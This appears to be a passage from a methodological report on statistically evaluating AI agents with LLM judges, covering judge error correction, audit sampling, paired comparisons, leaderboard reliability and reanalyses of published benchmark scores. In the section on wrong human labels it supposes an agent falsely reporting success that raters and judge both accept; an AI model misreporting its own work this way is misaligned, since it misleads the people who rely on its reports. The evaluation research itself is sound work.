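*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves more generally that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. An agent's accuracy here is how often it succeeds, so the limit applies if the agent serves 95% of users and the judge labels 95% of episodes correctly. Half of the judge's "not served" verdicts would be wrong in that case, as with human raters of the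 same accuracy.

The shop's judge is right in 81% of episodes and the shop's agent serves about 60% of users, so this limit doesn't apply yet, but it would if the agent improved enough. If the agent served 95% of users and the judge's error rates stayed the same, the largest possible saving would fall from 37% of the labels to 20%. Judges therefore tend to save least on the best agents, where evaluators need many labels to find the few failures.

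Savings on real agents vary. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, calculated how much each human or test-based label would gain in value from an unlimited supply of judge labels:

| Episodes | Value of each label | Largest saving |
|---|---|---|
| Web tasks in AgentRewardBench | 1.64 | 39% |
| Airline requests in τ-bench | 1.30 | 23% |
| Retail requests in τ-bench | 1.16 | 14% |
| Coding tasks in SWE-bench Verified | 1.13 | 12% |

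These are averages over several judges, so a developer who picked the best judge could save more. The judges of coding tasks included GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so outdated models don't explain the small savings there. Li gave the judges only the issue and the agent's patch, and a judge that could run the code might do better.

Lee and colleagues calculated how accurate a judge must be for the Rogan-Gladen correction to beat human labels alone, assuming unlimited judge labels and equal sensitivity and specificity. Both must be at least 86% for an agent that serves 60% of users, and at least 93% for one that serves 90%. The shop's judge falls well short on specificity, so its Rogan-Gladen margin is nearly twice the margin from human labels alone.

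### Testing whether an agent is good enough

Sometimes the shop needs only a yes or no answer, such as whether the agent fails fewer than half its users. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same error rates to build a test for such questions. An agent that should fail the test has at most about a 5% chance of passing.

The shop first calculates the judged failure rate for an agent exactly at the limit, failing half its users. The judge fails 60% of unserved episodes and 5% of served ones, so this rate would be 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 5% = 32.5%. The shop then lowers this threshold to 25.9% to allow for random error in both the main test and the audit set. The judge failed 25% of the main test, so the agent narrowly passes.

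Using the 200 human labels alone gives a wider margin. The observed failure rate is 40%, and it only needs to be below 44.2%. Feng and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels, and in experiments on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers. Their test approved more of the agents that deserved it than human labels alone did, but only when the judge was good. PPI usually did better than their test, but they argue that their method is useful because it shows how good the judge is, which helps evaluators choose one.

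They also measured what they call the oracle gap. If the evaluator knew the judge's error rates exactly, the test would beat every practical method they tried, including PPI. The small audit set therefore limits the test as much as the judge does.

Feng and colleagues' 5% limit on false approvals is approximate. They describe it as guaranteed in finite samples, but their theorem includes an error term that disappears only as the samples grow. They also warn that the limit may be unreliable with very few audited failures.

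### Choosing the audit set

All these calculations assume that the audit set is a random sample, or at least that the evaluator knows how it differs from one. Suppose the shop had its raters check 100 episodes that the judge passed and 100 that it failed. At the judge's usual accuracy, about 78 of the passes and 11 of the fails would turn out to be served. If the shop treated these 200 episodes as a random sample, it would calculate a sensitivity of 78 / 89, or 88%, and a specificity of 89 / 111, or 80%. The Rogan-Gladen formula would then give a served rate of 81%, which is further from the true rate than the uncorrected 75%.

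The labels themselves are fine, and the shop can still use them if it weights the two groups by their size in the main test:

0.75 × 78% + 0.25 × 11% = 61%

An evaluator can audit some kinds of episode more heavily than others as long as every episode has a known chance of selection. An episode with a one-in-four chance counts four times. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* recommends auditing most heavily the kinds of episode where the human label is hardest to predict. A small random pilot can show which kinds those are. For the shop, this would mean checking passes about 1.3 times as often as fails, but the gain in precision would be negligible, and a simple random sample is harder to get wrong.

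The judge can also help choose which episodes raters check. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026), which covers audits of model updates, uses a judge to direct raters towards suspicious cases. Because every case eligible for audit keeps a minimum chance of selection, a bad judge wastes rating time but doesn't make the interval invalid. But the shop can't properly weight episodes that customers complained about, because nobody knows how likely a dissatisfied customer is to complain.

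The size of the audit set depends on the margin the shop wants and the method it plans to use. These are the human labels it would need for a margin of 5 points, assuming unlimited judge labels, a served rate of 60% and the judge's current error rates:

| Method | Human labels needed |
|---|---|
| Tuned PPI | About 230 |
| PPI | About 270 |
| Human labels alone | About 370 |
| Rogan-Gladen | About 630 |

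The mix of served and unserved episodes affects the margin of error of the Rogan-Gladen correction, as does the total number. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a small pilot of about ten of each, then collecting more of whichever kind adds more uncertainty. The shop's 80 unserved and 120 served episodes are already close enough to the best mix. By the variance formula, about 112 unserved and 88 served would narrow the margin only from 12.4 to 12.1 points. That mix would also be hard to arrange, because the shop doesn't know which kind an episode is until somebody has labelled it.

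An evaluator who wants to estimate what each combination of a panel's verdicts means needs a larger audit set. Seven judges that each pass or fail an episode can produce 128 combinations, and most would rarely or never appear among 200 episodes. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, compared this approach with simpler ones, such as a weighted average of the judges' scores. The simpler methods had lower error in 16 of 20 pairings of data set and label budget.

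The shop should also choose its judge before it looks at the audit set. If it tries ten sets of instructions and keeps the one that agrees best with the 200 labels, that judge's measured error rates will probably be too low. Feng and colleagues advise using separate data to choose the judge.

An evaluator who recalculates the interval after every label and stops when the result looks decisive will be wrong more often than the interval's stated error rate. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* simulated 200 audits that recalculated a 95% interval after each of up to 3,000 episodes. Every interval contained the true rate in only 53.5% of the audits. The paper also describes a wider interval that remains valid however often the evaluator recalculates it. In the paper's simulations, every interval of this type contained the true rate in 99.5% of the audits. If the shop fixes the number of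 labels in advance, it can use the ordinary interval.

### When the judge's error rates change

Auditing the judge once and reusing its sensitivity and specificity for later versions of the agent saves money. Lee and colleagues' case for the Rogan-Gladen correction depends on this reuse being safe. They assume that the judge's verdict depends, at least on average, only on whether the episode truly succeeded.

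The shop's own audit set gives a reason for doubt, because the judge caught 70% of the clear failures but only 30% of the contested ones. If customers began to make more ambiguous requests, so that half of all failures were contested, the specificity would fall from 60% to 50% without any change to the judge. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* gives the resulting bias:

bias = [θ × (new sensitivity − old sensitivity) + (1 − θ) × (old specificity − new specificity)] / old J

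With a true served rate of 60% and the same sensitivity as before, the bias is 0.4 × 0.10 / 0.55, or about 7 points. The corrected rate would be 67%.

Real error rates vary much more than this. In Li's study, GPT-6 Sol accepted between 2% and 69% of failed patches, depending on which of 35 coding agents had written them. Judges accepted more bad patches from the stronger agents, even when Li compared failures on the same task. An improved agent's failures may therefore be more convincing than its predecessor's, and correcting its score with the predecessor's specificity would then make it look better than it is.

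Li also tested the shortcut by measuring each judge's error rates on one version of an agent and using them to correct the next version's pass rate. Over 20 pairs of versions and three judges, the corrected rate differed from the coding tests' rate by an average of 19.5 points. In 35% of cases it fell below 0% or above 100%. Carrying error rates from one agent to the other in τ-bench gave an average error of 28 points on airline tasks and 46 on retail tasks. The judges there were poor at telling success from failure, with J as low as 0.11, and dividing by such a small J magnified small changes in their error rates. The error was only 6.7 points between the web agents in AgentRewardBench, where the judges were better.

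Evaluators could try to measure the judge's errors separately for different kinds of episode. Lee and colleagues suggest splitting episodes by features such as length, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a statistical model whose error rates can differ between groups. This approach needs many labels. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* simulated 48 groups, defined by episode length, task type and tool use, and required at least five successes and five failures in each. With 600 labels, only 21% of the new agent's episodes were in groups that met this requirement. With 4,800 labels, 80.5% were, but the average error was still 7.7 points. A fresh random audit of 12% of the new agent's episodes reduced the error to about 2 points.

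The shop should therefore audit a new random sample of episodes from each new version of the agent. The Rogan-Gladen correction then loses its main advantage, because that sample is what tuned PPI needs. The shop can still use the old labels to check whether the judge itself has changed, by having it label the same episodes again.

### When the human labels are wrong or disputed

Every method here treats the human label as the truth, so none of them corrects a mistake that the raters and the judge share. Suppose the agent falsely reported success in 20 of the audit episodes, and both raters and the judge passed all 20. With the right labels, the judge's sensitivity would be 94 / 100 and its specificity 48 / 100, and the Rogan-Gladen estimate would be 55%. The shop would instead report 64%, with an interval that doesn't allow for the error.

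Mistakes in the reference labels can also make a judge seem less accurate than it is. Li had GPT-5.5 review coding patches without seeing the test results or the judges' verdicts. GPT-5.5 agreed with the majority of judges in 23% of cases where they had accepted a patch that failed the tests, and in 49% of cases where they had rejected a patch that passed. When the judges and the tests agreed, GPT-5.5 disagreed with them in only 3% of cases. These figures suggest that some of the judges' measured errors are really errors in the tests, but they don't prove it, because GPT-5.5 may make the same mistakes as the judges.

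A judge can also disagree with the labels because it applies a different rule. In τ-bench, the shop's policy forbids agents from calling a tool and writing to the customer in the same turn, but the scripted grader doesn't check for this. GPT-6 Sol rejected 350 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's conversations that the script had passed, and it cited this rule in almost a third of them. A correction based on the script's labels would count all 350 as the judge's mistakes and raise Claude's rate, which is right only if the company cares about the outcome and not about enforcing its policy. Evaluators have to decide which standard they want before correcting the rate, because the correction replaces the judge's standard with that of the reference labels.

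The shop faces a similar decision about its 35 contested episodes. The judge passed 28 of them, so their labels affect its measured error rates as well as the human served rate:

| Treatment of contested episodes | Sensitivity | Specificity | Rogan-Gladen | Human labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as served | 91% | 70% | 73% | 70% |
| Exclude them | 95% | 70% | 69% | 64% |
| Adjudicate them | 95% | 60% | 64% | 60% |
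| Count them as not served | 95% | 52% | 57% | 52.5% |

The corrected rate varies by 16 points across the rows, even though the agent, the judge and the judge's 75% pass rate stay the same. Excluding the contested episodes is especially misleading because the main test still contains similar ones.

Tuned PPI doesn't remove the problem, because its estimate still ranges from 53% to 71% depending on how the shop treats the contested episodes. With random error included, the range is 47% to 76%, compared with 42% to 84% for the Rogan-Gladen correction. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't yet handle tasks on which people disagree. They suggest treating the true label as unknown, as the Dawid-Skene model does, but that would help only with raters' slips.

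## When one agent can be called better than another

The corrected rate describes one agent, but the shop may also need to decide whether a new agent should replace it. Suppose the old and new agents each attempt the same 200 tasks once, and human raters label all 400 episodes. These are the invented results:

| | Old agent: served | Old agent: not served | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New agent: served | 98 | 30 | 128 |
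| New agent: not served | 18 | 54 | 72 |
| Total | 116 | 84 | 200 |

The new agent served the user in 64% of tasks and the old one in 58%, a gap of 6 percentage points.

### Comparing agents on the same tasks

If the shop treated the two sets of results as unrelated samples, it would add their variances:

SE(unpaired) = √(0.64 × 0.36 / 200 + 0.58 × 0.42 / 200) = 4.9 points

The gap would then be 6 points, plus or minus 9.5. But that margin doesn't account for both agents having attempted the same tasks. If the sample happened to contain many hard tasks, both rates would be too low, and the gap between them might hardly change.

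A *paired comparison* uses the difference on each task. The difference is 1 if only the new agent served the user, −1 if only the old agent did, and 0 if they had the same result. The standard error of the gap is the ordinary standard error of these 200 differences:

SE(paired) = √[((30 + 18) / 200 − 0.06²) / 200] = 3.4 points

Pairing reduces the margin to 6.7 points without more data. Miller shows that pairing helps whenever two models tend to do poorly on the same questions. The correlation between the two agents' results is 0.50 here, and it was 0.62 for the pairs of coding agents that Li compared.

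The paired interval runs from −0.7 to 12.7 points, so the shop can't rule out that the new agent is slightly worse. Only the 48 tasks on which the agents' results differ help show which is better. If the agents were equally good, each of those tasks would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 18 would occur about 11% of the time. The result doesn't show that the agents are equally good either, since the interval includes a 12-point improvement. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution*, a guide for researchers, warns against treating an interval that includes zero as proof of no difference.

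The shop can work out in advance how many tasks it needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap δ, the number is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the differences / δ²

where 0.84 is the value that corresponds to an 80% chance. For a gap of 6 points this gives about 515 tasks, or about 1,030 for each agent if they attempted different tasks. With only 200 shared tasks, the gap would have to be 9.6 points.

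Repeated attempts can also make smaller gaps detectable. In one of Miller's examples, which has 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5. The reduction is large because pairing has already removed much of the variation between questions, so most of the remaining variation comes from chance in individual answers.

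### Why overlapping error bars mislead

Readers often compare two agents by checking whether their error bars overlap, but this can miss differences that a direct comparison would detect. The new agent's 95% interval runs from 57% to 71% and the old agent's from 51% to 65%. These intervals overlap, and would until the gap between the two agents' rates reached about 13.5 points, the sum of the two margins. An unpaired comparison would detect a difference at 9.5 points and a paired one at about 6.7.

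Adding the margins is too strict because it assumes that chance has pushed one rate up and the other down, both by the full margin. If two agents have equal margins and independent errors, the margin for the difference between their rates is only 1.41 times the margin for one agent. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 2* reports informal polls in which most scientists judged two methods equivalent because their error bars overlapped, although the difference was significant.

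AI companies usually draw error bars of one standard error, which can make a gap between two agents look statistically significant when it isn't. Two such bars of equal length stop overlapping at a gap of 2 standard errors, but an unpaired comparison needs about 2.8 for significance at the 5% level. Publishing the gap with its own confidence interval is safer.

### When the judge creates the gap

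An LLM judge can make one of two equally good agents look better. Suppose that both agents truly serve 60% of users and that the judge's sensitivity is 95% for both. It wrongly passes 30% of the old agent's failures but 45% of the new agent's, perhaps because the new agent writes more convincing closing messages. The judged rates are

old agent: 0.60 × 95% + 0.40 × 30% = 69%

new agent: 0.60 × 95% + 0.40 × 45% = 75%

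The 6-point gap comes entirely from the judge, so adding tasks wouldn't remove it. If the new agent served only 48% of users, this judge would still score it level with the old one.

Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives a general formula:

error in the gap = bias for the new agent − bias for the old agent

The judge's bias for each agent is the share of all that agent's episodes that the judge wrongly passes minus the share it wrongly fails. Here it is 18% − 3% = 15 points for the new agent and 12% − 3% = 9 points for the old one. The judge's average accuracy of 82% doesn't show this difference.

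A judge with the same error rates for both agents makes the true gap between them look smaller but keeps their order. The shop's original judge has a Youden's index of 0.55, so a true gap of 6 points would appear as 3.3.

Crayton tested the problem on chatbots that had to answer questions about invented films, cities and scientists. An automatic scorer flagged unsupported claims after different follow-up prompts. It agreed with a reference rater, itself a language model, on 92% of 288 responses. But the share of acceptable responses that it wrongly flagged ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across prompts. That range could be due to chance, since each rate came from fewer than 40 responses. A larger test on 300 matched cases gave clearer evidence. Compared with a neutral prompt, a prompt expressing confidence in the chatbot's knowledge raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points according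 to the scorer, but by only 2.3 points according to the reference rater.

Li found a judge that reversed the order of two agents. On retail tasks in τ-bench, GPT-4o scored 9.0 points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the database check, with an interval from 2.5 to 16.0. GPT-6 Sol, acting as judge, scored GPT-4o 17.8 points higher than Claude, with an interval from 11.8 to 24.1. A shop that cared only about the outcome and relied on this judge would have been very confident in the wrong agent. The reversal was partly due to the rule against calling a tool and writing to the customer in the same turn, which all of Claude's conversations broke, compared with 43% of GPT-4o's successful ones.

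Such confident reversals may be rare. Li also had three judges compare 20 pairs of coding agents, mostly successive versions, and no judge confidently preferred an agent that the coding tests had shown to be worse. In 8 of the 60 comparisons, a judge found a clear improvement that the tests couldn't confirm, and in 3, a judge missed an improvement that the tests could confirm. One change to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered its test score by 0.4 points, but two judges scored it as an improvement of 8.0 and 9.6 points.

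Judges are least useful when two agents are close in quality, as they usually are when a developer is choosing between versions of an agent. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) compared a Claude Opus 4.8 judge with τ²-bench's own grading for 25 agents. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.94. But when two agents were less than 10 points apart, the judge preferred the one with the lower benchmark score 31% of the time (95% interval 12% to 50%), compared with less than 1% for pairs further apart. Some of the disagreements may be due to random error in the benchmark scores.

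Correcting both agents' rates with the same set of error rates can still reverse their order. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* shows that this happens whenever the correction's bias in favour of the worse agent exceeds the true gap. Fiedler found an example in biology questions, where one judge had a Youden's index of 0.18 for one model's answers and 0.53 for the other's, and a shared correction put the wrong model ahead with high confidence. In Li's coding comparisons, reusing the old version's error rates made the average error in the estimated gap about five times as large.

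The shop should instead have people label both agents' episodes on the same random sample of tasks. It can then apply tuned PPI to the difference on each task, but using the judge won't save much labelling. With 80 labelled coding tasks, Li's intervals for the gap averaged 14.2 points wide, compared with 14.9 without a judge. Judges' labels correlated less with the difference between two agents (0.21) than with one agent's results (0.31).

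### Comparing many agents at once

Ten agents make 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good and an evaluator tested each pair at the usual 5% level, about two pairs would show a significant difference by chance alone. An evaluator who reported only those two would be presenting chance differences as real ones.

*Holm's correction* limits the chance of even one such false result to 5%. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, checks that the smallest is below 0.05/45, the next below 0.05/44, and so on, and stops at the first one that isn't below its limit. A shop that compares only two agents, chosen before seeing the results, doesn't need the correction.

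Ignoring that some tasks are related can also produce false winners. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* simulated eight equally good agents on 400 tasks from 40 software projects. Treating the tasks as independent produced at least one false winner in 18.8% of simulations. Clustering by project and applying Holm's correction reduced this to 3.5%.

Im combined all these precautions in a test of "gates", checks meant to stop an agent from making changes too early. Each agent attempted every task three times with gates and three times without. Im calculated the difference in successes for each task, which kept attempts at the same task together, then randomly reversed the signs of these differences 20,000 times to see how large a total difference chance alone would produce. Im also applied Holm's correction across all eight tests. In the most promising case, gates seemed to reduce premature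 changes, but the p-value was 0.121 even before the correction.

When it is unclear which agent is better in many pairs, a leaderboard can give each agent a range of ranks. For example, if one of ten agents is clearly better than two others and clearly worse than none, its rank could be anything from 1 to 8.

### Checking a leaderboard's claims

Huang proposed a procedure in September 2026 for deciding whether a published ranking shows that one agent is better than another. The evaluator first states the *target*, meaning the mix of tasks that the claim is about, and then checks each pair in this order:

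| Check | Label if the pair fails |
|---|---|
| Both agents have results for every kind of task in the target | Unsupported |
| Expert labels and cheaper labels pick the same winner | Verifier-sensitive |
| The interval for the gap excludes zero, and the gap is at least 2 points | Underpowered |
| Changing from the published task mix to the target doesn't reverse the order or clearly move the gap by more than 2 points | Target-sensitive |

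A pair that passes every check is "stable". The shop's two agents would be "underpowered", because their 6-point gap is large enough to matter but its interval includes zero.

In simulations with known answers, the procedure gave the right label at least 95% of the time. The 2-point margin is a default, and a shop could set a higher one if switching agents is expensive. Huang applies the margin to the estimated gap, not to the whole interval. A stable estimated gap of 3 points is above the default margin, but if its interval runs from 0.5 to 5.5, the true gap could still be too small to matter.

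Huang applied the procedure to the ten highest-scoring entries on SWE-bench Verified. The target gave equal weight to each of the 12 software projects behind the benchmark's 500 tasks. Of the 45 pairs of entries, 5 were stable, 1 was target-sensitive and 39 were underpowered. When Huang widened the intervals to cover all 45 pairs at once, every interval included zero.

One of the two joint leaders solved 79.2% of the tasks, two tasks more than another entry with 78.8%. When each project counted equally, the order reversed, with the joint leader at 76.8% and the other entry at 78.0%. Neither order is strong evidence that one agent is better, because both confidence intervals run from about 69% to at least 83%.

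These intervals are wide partly because the chosen target counts a project with few tasks as much as one with many. This makes them about twice as wide as the simple formula would give for the original scores. A buyer who cares about the original mix of tasks might be able to tell more of the pairs apart, but not two entries that differ by two tasks.

Other leaderboards gave clearer results. On DataAgentBench, which tests agents on data analysis, 10 of 28 pairs were underpowered. On AgentRewardBench, 4 of 6 pairs were stable by the experts' labels, even though a different judge would have changed the winner. Huang had to exclude the visual tasks from the target because Llama had skipped them.

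On τ²-bench, Huang compared four agents across airline, retail and telecom tasks, and all six pairwise comparisons were underpowered. The way the benchmark was run affected scores far more than the mix of tasks did. Weighting the three domains equally moved scores by at most 2.2 points, while o4-mini's telecom score ranged from 42.1% to 98.9% across four published test setups. A ranking that mixed those setups would mostly reflect which setup was used for each agent.

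Cost could also change which agent a buyer should choose. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest success rate of the four agents, but o4-mini was cheaper. By Huang's figures, o4-mini is the better choice if a successful episode is worth less than about $19 to the buyer. This calculation doesn't account for the margins of error in the estimated success rates.

### Ranking systems and ranking models

Leaderboards test a language model together with a scaffold, but readers often take the scores as a ranking of the models. *Generalizability theory*, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, provides a way to measure how well the same data support each claim. It divides the variation in scores into *signal*, the differences that the claim is about, and *noise*, other variation that could change the ranking:

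reliability = signal / (signal + noise)

Reliability is 1 if there is no noise and 0 if there is no signal. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied the theory to agent leaderboards. In this table, the variances are invented, but the last two columns follow their formulas:

| Source of variation | Variance | If ranking systems | If ranking models |
|---|---|---|---|
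| Some models are better overall | 1 | Signal | Signal |
| Some scaffolds are better overall | 0.5 | Signal | Cancels out |
| Some models suit certain scaffolds | 1 | Signal | Noise, divided by number of scaffolds |
| Some models suit certain tasks | 2 | Noise, divided by number of tasks | Noise, divided by number of tasks |
| Some scaffolds suit certain tasks | 2 | Noise, divided by number of tasks | Cancels out |
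| Everything else | 3.3 | Noise, divided by number of tasks | Noise, divided by tasks × scaffolds |

A *system* here is a model with its scaffold. Differences between scaffolds cancel out of a ranking of models if every model uses the same ones. With 50 tasks and two scaffolds, the reliabilities are

systems: 2.5 / (2.5 + 7.3/50) = 0.94

models: 1 / (1 + 1/2 + 2/50 + 3.3/100) = 0.64

Adding tasks can't raise the reliability for models above 1 / (1 + 1/2) = 0.67. The remaining noise comes from having only two scaffolds, which may suit some models better than others, and that advantage recurs on every new task. Testing each model with four scaffolds on 25 tasks would take the same number of episodes and raise the reliability to 0.73.

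Hardy and colleagues found the same pattern in nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of agent results. Reliability ranged from 0.94 to 0.99 for systems but from 0.15 to 0.84 for models. Adding an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised model reliability by less than 0.10 on every benchmark. On Online-Mind2Web, which tests agents on live websites, it would have risen only from 0.148 to 0.153.

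They also estimated how well two scaffolds would agree on the ranking of the same models. The estimates ranged from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers. They are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. The 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from nearly 0 to 0.58.

Spreading the tasks over several benchmarks helps support a claim about agents' work in general. Hardy and colleagues projected that, with the same total number of tasks, the reliability of a model ranking would rise from 0.44 with one benchmark to 0.75 with nine. About 14 tasks from each benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 for roughly $8,100, compared with more than $47,000 for running all nine in full. The shop would gain little from this because its customers don't ask for scientific code.

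A reliability of 0.99 for systems is compatible with Huang's finding that most top entries can't be separated, mainly because the two results compare different sets of agents. Suppose the scores on a leaderboard have a standard deviation of 15 points, and each score has a standard error of 3. Reliability is 15² / (15² + 3²) = 0.96, because strong systems are easy to tell from weak ones. Among ten leaders whose true scores have a standard deviation of only 1 point, it is 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.10. Hardy and colleagues likewise warn that reliability falls when the models compared are close in ability.

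A reliable ranking doesn't guarantee reliable scores. If every model used a worse scaffold, all their scores could fall without any change in the order. A shop whose contract requires a served rate of 65% therefore needs a precise estimate of its own system's rate, even if it already knows which agent is best.

High reliability also does not mean that the ranking is right. If a judge consistently passes more of one agent's failures than another's, the formula counts that advantage as signal.

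## Published results that changed on reanalysis

Researchers have found serious errors in published agent results by regrading episodes from their saved records, often without rerunning any agent.

### Grading that never ran

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, or HAL, tests language models on τ-bench's airline tasks with two scaffolds, a benchmark-specific one called Tool-Calling and a general-purpose agent called the Generalist. On the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database, the Generalist succeeded in 30% of episodes, 13 percentage points below Tool-Calling. It did worse with eight of the nine models that HAL ran under both. A reader could conclude that a general-purpose agent performs much worse on specialised work.

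*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Yangze Liu, 2026) traced the gap to how the Generalist ends its conversations. τ-bench grades an episode only if the agent uses a tool that ends it, such as a transfer to a human employee, or if the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. The Generalist often just sends a closing message and exits. The simulated customer usually doesn't reply with the signal, and in those episodes the grader doesn't run. HAL stored them as failures. The grader ran on 98% of Tool-Calling's episodes but only 51% of the Generalist's.

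Liu replayed the agents' recorded actions on a clean copy of the database and applied the benchmark's own rule to every episode. The Generalist's score rose from 30% to 43%, which closed the overall gap, while Tool-Calling's score barely changed. The Generalist still trails with seven of the nine models, but its leads with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash offset this. Several of the gaps are tiny, such as one point for GPT-5. Each model's Generalist score comes from only 40 to 82 episodes, and the simple formula gives a margin of about 15 points for 41 episodes. The data therefore no longer support a large general penalty for using the Generalist, but they can't show which scaffold is better for most individual models.

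The new score of 43% may also be too high. Most of the gain came from tasks where the right outcome leaves the database unchanged. On these tasks, τ-bench's database check passes an agent that does nothing. On tasks that require a change, the Generalist's score rose only from 28% to 33%. Those extra passes are more convincing because the agent had made the required change itself in all 23 episodes that produced them.

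Liu found two more errors in HAL's archive. τ-bench's grader carries out the reference solution to work out the correct final database, and the software adds those steps to the agent's list of actions. The grader's actions appeared in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of them, the agent had called no tools, but the record showed the complete correct solution. A rater or LLM judge who relied on those lists would credit the agent with the grader's work. HAL also counted the cost of some model calls twice, so it listed one $74.99 run at $149.98.

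HAL's maintainers reproduced all three errors and added notices to the leaderboard within five weeks of Liu's report in September 2026. The airline page now describes the Generalist's scores as a lower bound that readers can't compare directly with Tool-Calling's. The leaderboard still showed the old scores in early November. Liu also corrected the first report, which had counted 73 graded Generalist episodes as ungraded.

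### Old episodes under new rules

The developers of τ²-bench provide a command that re-grades saved episodes after they update the grader or the tasks. This is supposed to keep old and new scores comparable. Liu tried it on public records from three kinds of task:

| Tasks | What had changed | Effect of re-grading |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | The developers had fixed the grading code and announced it | 4 of 136 pairs of submissions changed order, and Gemini 3 Flash rose from ninth place to a tie for fifth |
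| Airline | The developers had revised the criteria for 14 of the 50 tasks | 77 of 800 verdicts changed, some in each direction, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed places |
| Telecom | The command misread how four files had been recorded | Scores fell by 59 to 82 points |

The banking and airline changes were deliberate, but only the banking update came with a warning that old and new scores were not comparable. The telecom result came from a fault in the command, which rebuilt the test without the simulated customer's tools, so every action the customer had taken failed during the replay. One score dropped from 99% to 17%, but the command still finished normally and printed the lower score.

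### Grading that read the wrong state

Junjie Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, found a different fault after collecting 4,320 episodes on 30 of τ-bench's retail tasks. To grade an episode, τ-bench records the state of the database, resets it, runs the reference solution and compares the two results. The verdict is correct, but the reference solution's changes stay in the database. This does no harm in τ-bench's own software, which grades each episode only once. Chen's software graded every episode again after the conversation ended. By then the database contained the reference solution's changes, so almost any episode passed the database check, including one where the agent only said goodbye.

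Chen corrected the labels by replaying each agent's recorded tool calls on a clean database. Overall success fell from 94.3% to 65.5%:

| Agent | Original success rate | Corrected success rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% |

The replay provides good evidence that the corrected labels are right. It reproduced all 33,402 of the tools' original responses exactly. It also gave the original label for all 137 episodes that had stopped at the step limit, which the fault could not have affected.

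DeepSeek's lead of 0.3 points in the original results could easily have been random error. After the correction, Qwen3.7-Plus was 8.8 points ahead of DeepSeek (95% interval 2.0 to 15.6), and Qwen3.8-Max was 7.6 points ahead (0.5 to 14.7). Both intervals exclude zero, which indicates a real difference that did not appear in the original results. Qwen3.7-Plus and Qwen3.8-Max were too close to separate, and Qwen3.8-Flash was last before and after the correction.

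### Faulty rules, tasks and reference answers

The number of reviewers and their agreement matter more when reviewers must judge whether a task is fair or a rule is too strict than when they check a fact, such as whether a grader ran on the right database.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 150 episodes that five benchmarks had marked as failures and concluded that 23 of the verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 episodes the agent had done the task but the script had rejected the result. In the other 7 the task was broken, as when an agent had to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. The paper found no wrong verdicts among 24 episodes from WorkArena, a test of office software.

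These figures can't be turned into a corrected success rate because Dong, Ma and colleagues didn't review any passes, and some of those may have been wrong too. If an agent had passed 30% of its tasks, counting the wrongly rejected episodes as successes would raise its rate to about 37.5%, but correcting any wrong passes would lower it.

A second review concerned ELT-Bench, where agents collect data from several sources and turn it into finished tables. Claude Sonnet 4.5, running in the SWE-Agent scaffold, got 46 of 203 tables right, or 22.66%. Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues (2026), in *ELT-Bench-Verified*, thought this suspiciously low because AI systems exceeded 81% on the related task of writing database queries. They had Claude Opus 4.5 investigate all 660 columns that didn't match the reference answers, and a data engineer checked its findings. They attributed 33% of the mismatches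 to the benchmark. For example, one script accepted a growth rate of 4.41 but not 0.0441, although the task had not asked for a percentage.

Zanoli and colleagues changed the scripts to accept equivalent formats and removed 30 columns whose reference values nobody could derive. SWE-Agent's score rose to 66 tables, or 32.51%. A simpler scaffold with the same model rose from 41 tables to 66, eliminating SWE-Agent's small lead. The conclusion that agents fail at most of this work still held, and agent errors still accounted for two-thirds of the mismatches.

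They kept another 32 columns with ambiguous descriptions, arguing that agents should be able to handle ambiguity. One column asks for a football team's wins in "the 2010 season", which could mean 2009/10 or 2010/11. Only one reading matches the reference, so some reasonable answers still count as failures in the corrected score.

The third review examined SWE-Bench Pro, a coding test that OpenAI had recommended. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* made the recommendation in February 2026, when it proposed SWE-Bench Pro as a newer alternative. By July, OpenAI had reviewed that test too. According to its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, and a team of software engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated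 that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation.

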